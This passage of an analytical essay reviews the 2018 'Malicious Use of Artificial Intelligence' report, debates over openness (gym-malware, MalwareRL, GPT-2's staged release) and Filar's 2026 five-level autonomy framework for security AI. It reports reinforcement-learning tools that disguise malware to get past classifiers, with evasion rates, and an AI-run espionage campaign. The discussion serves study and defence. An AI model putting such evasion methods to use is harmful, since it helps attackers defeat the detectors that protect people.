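The evidence is mixed on the prediction that attacks would become harder to attribute. The Commission has not named its attackers, but Anthropic could investigate a campaign that ran on its own product. Attackers who run open models on their own computers leave no record of their activity with an AI company.

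Filar was right that attackers would adopt AI once it became worthwhile, but he seems to have been wrong about the main reason. He expected stronger defences to force the change. In 2026 attackers were using AI against old weaknesses that organisations had left open, because AI made those weaknesses easier to find and exploit. In the same interview, Filar also pointed out that ready-made models and simple programming tools were letting people without specialist training use AI, which is much closer to what happened with Artex.

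His estimate of 12 to 24 months is hard to judge. If he meant attacks run largely by AI, he was several years too early, since the campaign Anthropic reported came to light seven and a half years after the interview. If he meant malware that AI had altered to evade antivirus products, attackers could have been making it by 2020 without anyone noticing, because the file might not show how they made it.

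## Proposals for dual-use research and how they were received

Brundage and colleagues made four general recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses of AI.
2. AI researchers should take dual use seriously, let it influence what they work on, and alert the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application.
3. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
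4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups, businesses, ethicists and the general public.

The report's recommendations are mild. Participants in the Oxford workshop had worried that policymakers with little technical understanding would write bad rules, and that researchers would avoid the subject for fear of harming their field's reputation and funding. The first two recommendations respond to those worries. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" presents its more specific ideas as topics for further study, to avoid proposing detailed measures that might not work.

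### Borrowing from computer security

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" recommends only one of the security practices it discusses outright, which is red teaming. It says AI developers should make this a priority, especially for critical systems. Many of the attacks it describes were hypothetical, and a red team could find out how much skill each one takes by trying it. The report suggests exercises like DARPA's hacking contest but with a wider range of attacks, including attempts to manipulate people. A margin note cites Endgame's malware experiment as an example of work already under way. The report leaves open how organisations could share what they learn without also teaching attackers.

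"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" is less definite about responsible disclosure, and asks whether AI needs its own procedure for reporting flaws confidentially. It is less clear with AI systems than with ordinary software whom to tell, how long to wait, or what would count as a patch. The report even asks whether everyone should assume AI systems are vulnerable until someone proves them secure, which would make private warnings unnecessary.

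Filar was more confident about the comparison with information security. He told CyberWire that people should look to that field first, "as kind of a standard on how to handle this", because its researchers had long dealt with tools that others used to do harm. He did not think they had perfected their methods, but he called disclosure "reasonably effective" and said that, together with red teaming and similar practices, it gave other fields a roadmap.

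Filar also thought policymakers needed educating. Members of Congress had recently questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about the company's use of personal data. Filar thought data collection was fairly easy for legislators to understand, but realistic machine-made propaganda was much harder. He wanted researchers to attack their own systems and report the results to policymakers.

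### Where the comparison breaks down

The case for disclosing software flaws depends heavily on patches. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a good fix exists, how many people will work on one, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. (Allan Dafoe also co-wrote the 2018 report.)

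Most of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers may well find the same flaw themselves, so secrecy protects people less than it might seem. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which is expensive and inconvenient.

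A malware classifier falls somewhere between these cases. Its vendor can easily send a retrained version to every customer, but in Endgame's experiment retraining made the attack only somewhat less successful, whereas a patch would have removed the problem. The comparison is weaker still for AI that works as intended but is misused. If a criminal uses a text generator to write phishing emails, the weakness lies in the people who believe them, and a vendor can't fix that with a software update.

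Filar's argument is strongest for flaws in AI systems, his own specialty, and weakest for propaganda and deception, whose specialists had come to him and Anderson for advice. The case for red teaming is stronger than the case for disclosure, because an organisation that finds a weakness it cannot fix can still decide not to rely on that system for anything important.

### Questions about openness

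Brundage and colleagues also ask whether researchers should delay or withhold some AI findings. They stress that openness helps researchers build on one another's work, collaborate, and apply theoretical advances in many areas. They say they want to start a discussion, not to propose a particular solution, and they warn companies against using fears of misuse as an excuse to protect themselves from competition.

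One idea is pre-publication risk assessment, in which researchers would consider what could happen if a capability became widely available and then decide how much to share. They could give a vague description of what they had achieved, an outline of the algorithm, or the full code with a trained model and tutorials. The less they share, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, which makes misuse harder but also slows legitimate research. The report's example is software that imitates a particular person's voice, which could help criminals with spear phishing but also help security researchers test defences.

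Another idea is for a central provider to let customers use an AI system over the internet while keeping the underlying code private. The provider can limit how fast anyone uses the system, ban malicious uses in its terms, and take legal action against customers who break them. However, well-meaning researchers also lose access to the code, and a determined attacker may be able to reconstruct a model by sending it many queries. Some people at the workshop thought the resulting concentration of power would be the biggest danger from AI.

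Central access let Anthropic investigate the 2025 espionage campaign. But it gives providers no control over open models that people run themselves, and illegal resale of access makes it harder for providers to know who their customers are.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" seems in places to lean towards more caution about openness, though it does not formally recommend it. Its summary speaks of a "need to reimagine norms and institutions" around openness, starting with pre-publication risk assessment, and a later chapter calls such assessment "vital" if the best-resourced organisations are the first to adopt defences. The report also acknowledges that restricting code is unlikely to work fully on its own, since capable attackers can steal it.

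### Endgame's own tools

One question in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" is whether researchers should assess the risks before publishing "work specifically related to digital security or adversarial machine learning". Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems. Filar and Anderson had published this kind of work with their colleagues a month before the report came out, along with gym-malware, a free program for training software to disguise malware.

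"When I tell people what I'm trying to do, it raises eyebrows," Anderson said in The Register's *In the red corner* (2017). He explained that the disguised files would help train better detectors. Anderson and colleagues gave the same reason in the paper and added that an automated attacker can reveal a product's weaknesses. They invited other researchers to contribute new ways of altering files and to run the program against their own detectors.

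These are good reasons for building the tool, but they do not address how much its release might help criminals. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the automated attacker may be at least as capable as real ones, which would make its output useful for training. If they are right, the same capability could make a free copy useful to real attackers.

Endgame defended the general practice more fully in 2019, when it co-sponsored a public contest. Entrants had to alter fifty malicious files so that they still worked but got past up to three open-source classifiers, and the winner had to publish the solution. In Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, which first appeared on Endgame's blog, Endgame said that hiding how a defence works does not make it secure ("no security by obscurity"). It argued that defenders benefit from knowing which changes attackers might make. It acknowledged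 that real attackers more often change a program's source code, or the way they compile it, than edit the finished file.

That last point suggests that gym-malware gave criminals little they needed. Its results suggest the same, since changes chosen by a trained agent worked hardly better than random ones. A risk assessment might well have supported its release. But in public, Endgame argued for sharing evasion methods in general and did not estimate who would gain from this particular program. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a technique but could not have invented it. Releasing a working program as well as a paper makes that group larger.

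Filar revived the tool in 2021 as MalwareRL. In his project notes, *Malware Bypass Research using Reinforcement Learning*, he says he did so because nobody was maintaining the original, it relied on outdated software, and he wanted to add more classifiers and more ways of altering files. In a test on 250 files, random changes alone got past two freely available classifiers 89.2% and 88.5% of the time. Filar does not assess in the notes how criminals might use the tool. *MalwareRL*, a more recent description on his website, repeats the reasons and results without discussing misuse.

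Filar's 2018 interview with CyberWire suggests why he may not have seen a conflict. Asked whether policy could keep up with AI, he replied that researchers should be "more open with a lot of the research that we're doing" and should red-team it. The 2018 report's section on openness draws mainly on computer security's tradition of delaying publication while a vendor fixes a flaw. Endgame followed another tradition in the field, publishing attacks so that everyone can prepare for them.

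### Press and industry reactions

Much of the press coverage focused on danger and secrecy. Simonite (2018), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid* in Wired, described the list of threats as "unpleasant and sometimes lurid". An MIT Technology Review article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project compared the scenarios to *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, and said that some AI research might need to stay secret. According to BigDATAwire's *‘Dual-Use’ AI Poses New Security Threats*, the researchers argued that developers must deal with malicious uses before they release code, which is a firmer position than any in the report's section on openness.

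Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* treated the openness questions as a plan to keep AI in the hands of "a select few". It objected that secrecy would not stop criminals and might hold back people trying to do good. It argued that researchers already struggled to reproduce one another's results and that outsiders needed to examine algorithms for bias. These are real drawbacks, but the article overstated the report's proposals. It also suggested that an expert "Algorithm Safety Board" could test AI systems before their release, which is similar to the risk assessment it was criticising.

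Futurism also quoted Jon Collins, a British technology analyst, who complained that the report said little about how likely its scenarios were. "We can all conjure disaster scenarios," he wrote, but people can set priorities only after assessing the risks. The criticism is fair. The four recommendations are general enough not to need probabilities, but anyone deciding which research to withhold would need at least a rough idea of the likely harm.

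The warmest responses came from organisations with a stake in the report. OpenAI, which employed three of the authors, endorsed red teaming and confidential reporting of flaws. It listed pre-publication risk assessments and selective sharing among trusted organisations as "potential solutions". Cussins, writing for one of the report's funders, thought the report advanced the discussion and praised its scenarios as a way to explore possible policies.

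Security executives were more divided. In SecurityWeek's *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, Steve Grobman, chief technology officer of the antivirus company McAfee, said the priority should be to understand how attackers could use AI, not to limit progress in the field. Chris Roberts of the security company Acalvio dreaded the involvement of policymakers, whom he considered about five years behind. Filar wanted to educate policymakers instead.

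SecurityWeek also quoted a tweet by Thomas Dullien, a mathematician at Google, who argued that nobody can establish in advance whether research is dual-use. He wrote that researchers can usually choose only between useful and useless work. This is a strong argument against vetting basic research, whose applications may be years away, but it is much less convincing for a program designed to get malware past antivirus software, because the harmful use is obvious from the start.

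Joshua Saxe, chief data scientist at the security company Sophos, raised a case that supports review before publication. Stanford researchers had released an algorithm meant to infer from photographs whether someone was gay. Critics warned that authoritarian governments could use it for persecution, but nobody heard those warnings until after the release. An earlier review would at least have given the critics a chance to speak. Saxe also noted that "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" omitted the use of machine learning to identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

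Anderson told SecurityWeek that the industry knew attackers could evade or abuse machine learning, but not necessarily how. He thought few data scientists in security were considering how people might misuse their products. An attacker might, for example, provoke so many false alarms that an analyst could not keep up. He described three precautions at Endgame:

- limit what the AI can do on a customer's computer
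- restrict the data it takes in, and check the suppliers of that data
- look for the model's blind spots before and after release, by hand if necessary

### Staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI put a form of delayed publication into practice in February 2019, a year after the report, when it announced a set of language models called GPT-2. It held back the larger models because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the models in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

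Shevlane and Dafoe trace that phrase to computer security and do not credit the 2018 report with the decision. Some influence is plausible, since OpenAI endorsed similar ideas when the report came out. But OpenAI said then that it had spent two years working on its internal policies, so its staff may have brought these ideas to the report rather than taken them from it.

OpenAI's critics also used ideas from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his team later published one in full, he accepted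 that there were dangers but said they were a reason for more openness, so that researchers could study the models and guard against misuse.

A team at the University of Washington built Grover to generate fake news so that people could study the threat and develop defences. The team published the code but at first gave the larger trained models only to researchers who asked by email, then released them openly several months later. This resembles the selective sharing described in the 2018 report, although Shevlane and Dafoe again say the team's reasoning came from computer security.

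*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) helps explain why these arguments did not address each other. People disagree about how much harm misuse would do, how well withholding research prevents it, and whether future systems will be more dangerous. Socher at first disputed the harm, while the Brown students disputed how well withholding would work. Someone could accept both objections and still support staged release as practice for more powerful models.

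Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software. They also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They argue that a researcher should ask what decision would be best if the whole field adopted it. One company's delay, as with GPT-2, achieves little if other groups publish similar models straight away.

### Trust, Then Autonomy

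Filar's most recent proposal, *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026), describes a framework for AI that defenders use, which he presented at a security conference on 7 May 2026. He argues that companies sell products as "autonomous" when a person still has to approve every action. In his view, autonomy is something customers grant gradually, as evidence accumulates that it is justified, and not something a vendor can build into a product.

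The framework has five levels. Sublime Security's guide for buyers matches each one with a type of evidence and a form of human control.

| Level | What the AI does | Evidence that it works | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Provides information; people decide and act | Benchmark results | Records of how it reached its decisions |
| 2. Guided | Recommends actions and explains why | A repeatable set of tests | Approval before each action |
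| 3. Supervised | Acts within set limits | Confirmation of red-team testing | Review after it acts |
| 4. Conditional | Acts alone in well-tested situations | Monitoring of the model | Detecting and reversing mistakes |
| 5. Full autonomy | Acts alone across well-understood situations | Testing at level 4 | None listed |

Filar says a well-designed system at level 2 beats a poor one at level 4, so a higher level is not necessarily better. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, also has five levels, but it defines them by the user's role, from operator to observer, and treats autonomy as a choice for the developer.

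Filar's version centers on red teaming and audit. He wants buyers to ask whether both the vendor's own staff and outsiders have attacked the system, including with prompt injection, and what the vendor could show a regulator to explain a particular decision by the AI. He also wants a record complete enough to reconstruct every action, and a justified reason for every decision. Sublime's own agents only partly meet this standard, because the company cannot say which signal was decisive in a verdict.

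The framework is also vague about what counts as enough evidence. It calls for rates of missed attacks and false alarms but sets no figure for moving up a level, so two customers could reach different decisions from the same results. Level 5 is the hardest to justify. Attackers adapt, as Filar emphasises, so a good record at level 4 may be a poor guide to performance against the next kind of attack, and at level 5 the guide lists no human control to catch new attacks. Sublime also has a commercial interest here, because it sells agents that customers can move up these levels.

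Filar does not mention the 2018 report in his description of the framework, or in the company blog post that launched it, *Introducing a new framework for evaluating autonomy in security AI*, though his website calls the work by Brundage and colleagues "foundational". The report is mainly about people who use AI to attack, while the framework is about how far to trust AI in defence. Still, some of his ideas have carried over. In 2018 he told CyberWire that vendors should be able to explain why their AI had classified a file as malicious, and he expected them to take this more seriously within 12 to 18 months. Eight years later he was still advising customers to ask vendors for these explanations. He also argues that the failures of AI agents show up early in security because attackers are always looking for them. In 2018 he similarly argued that other fields should learn from security first.
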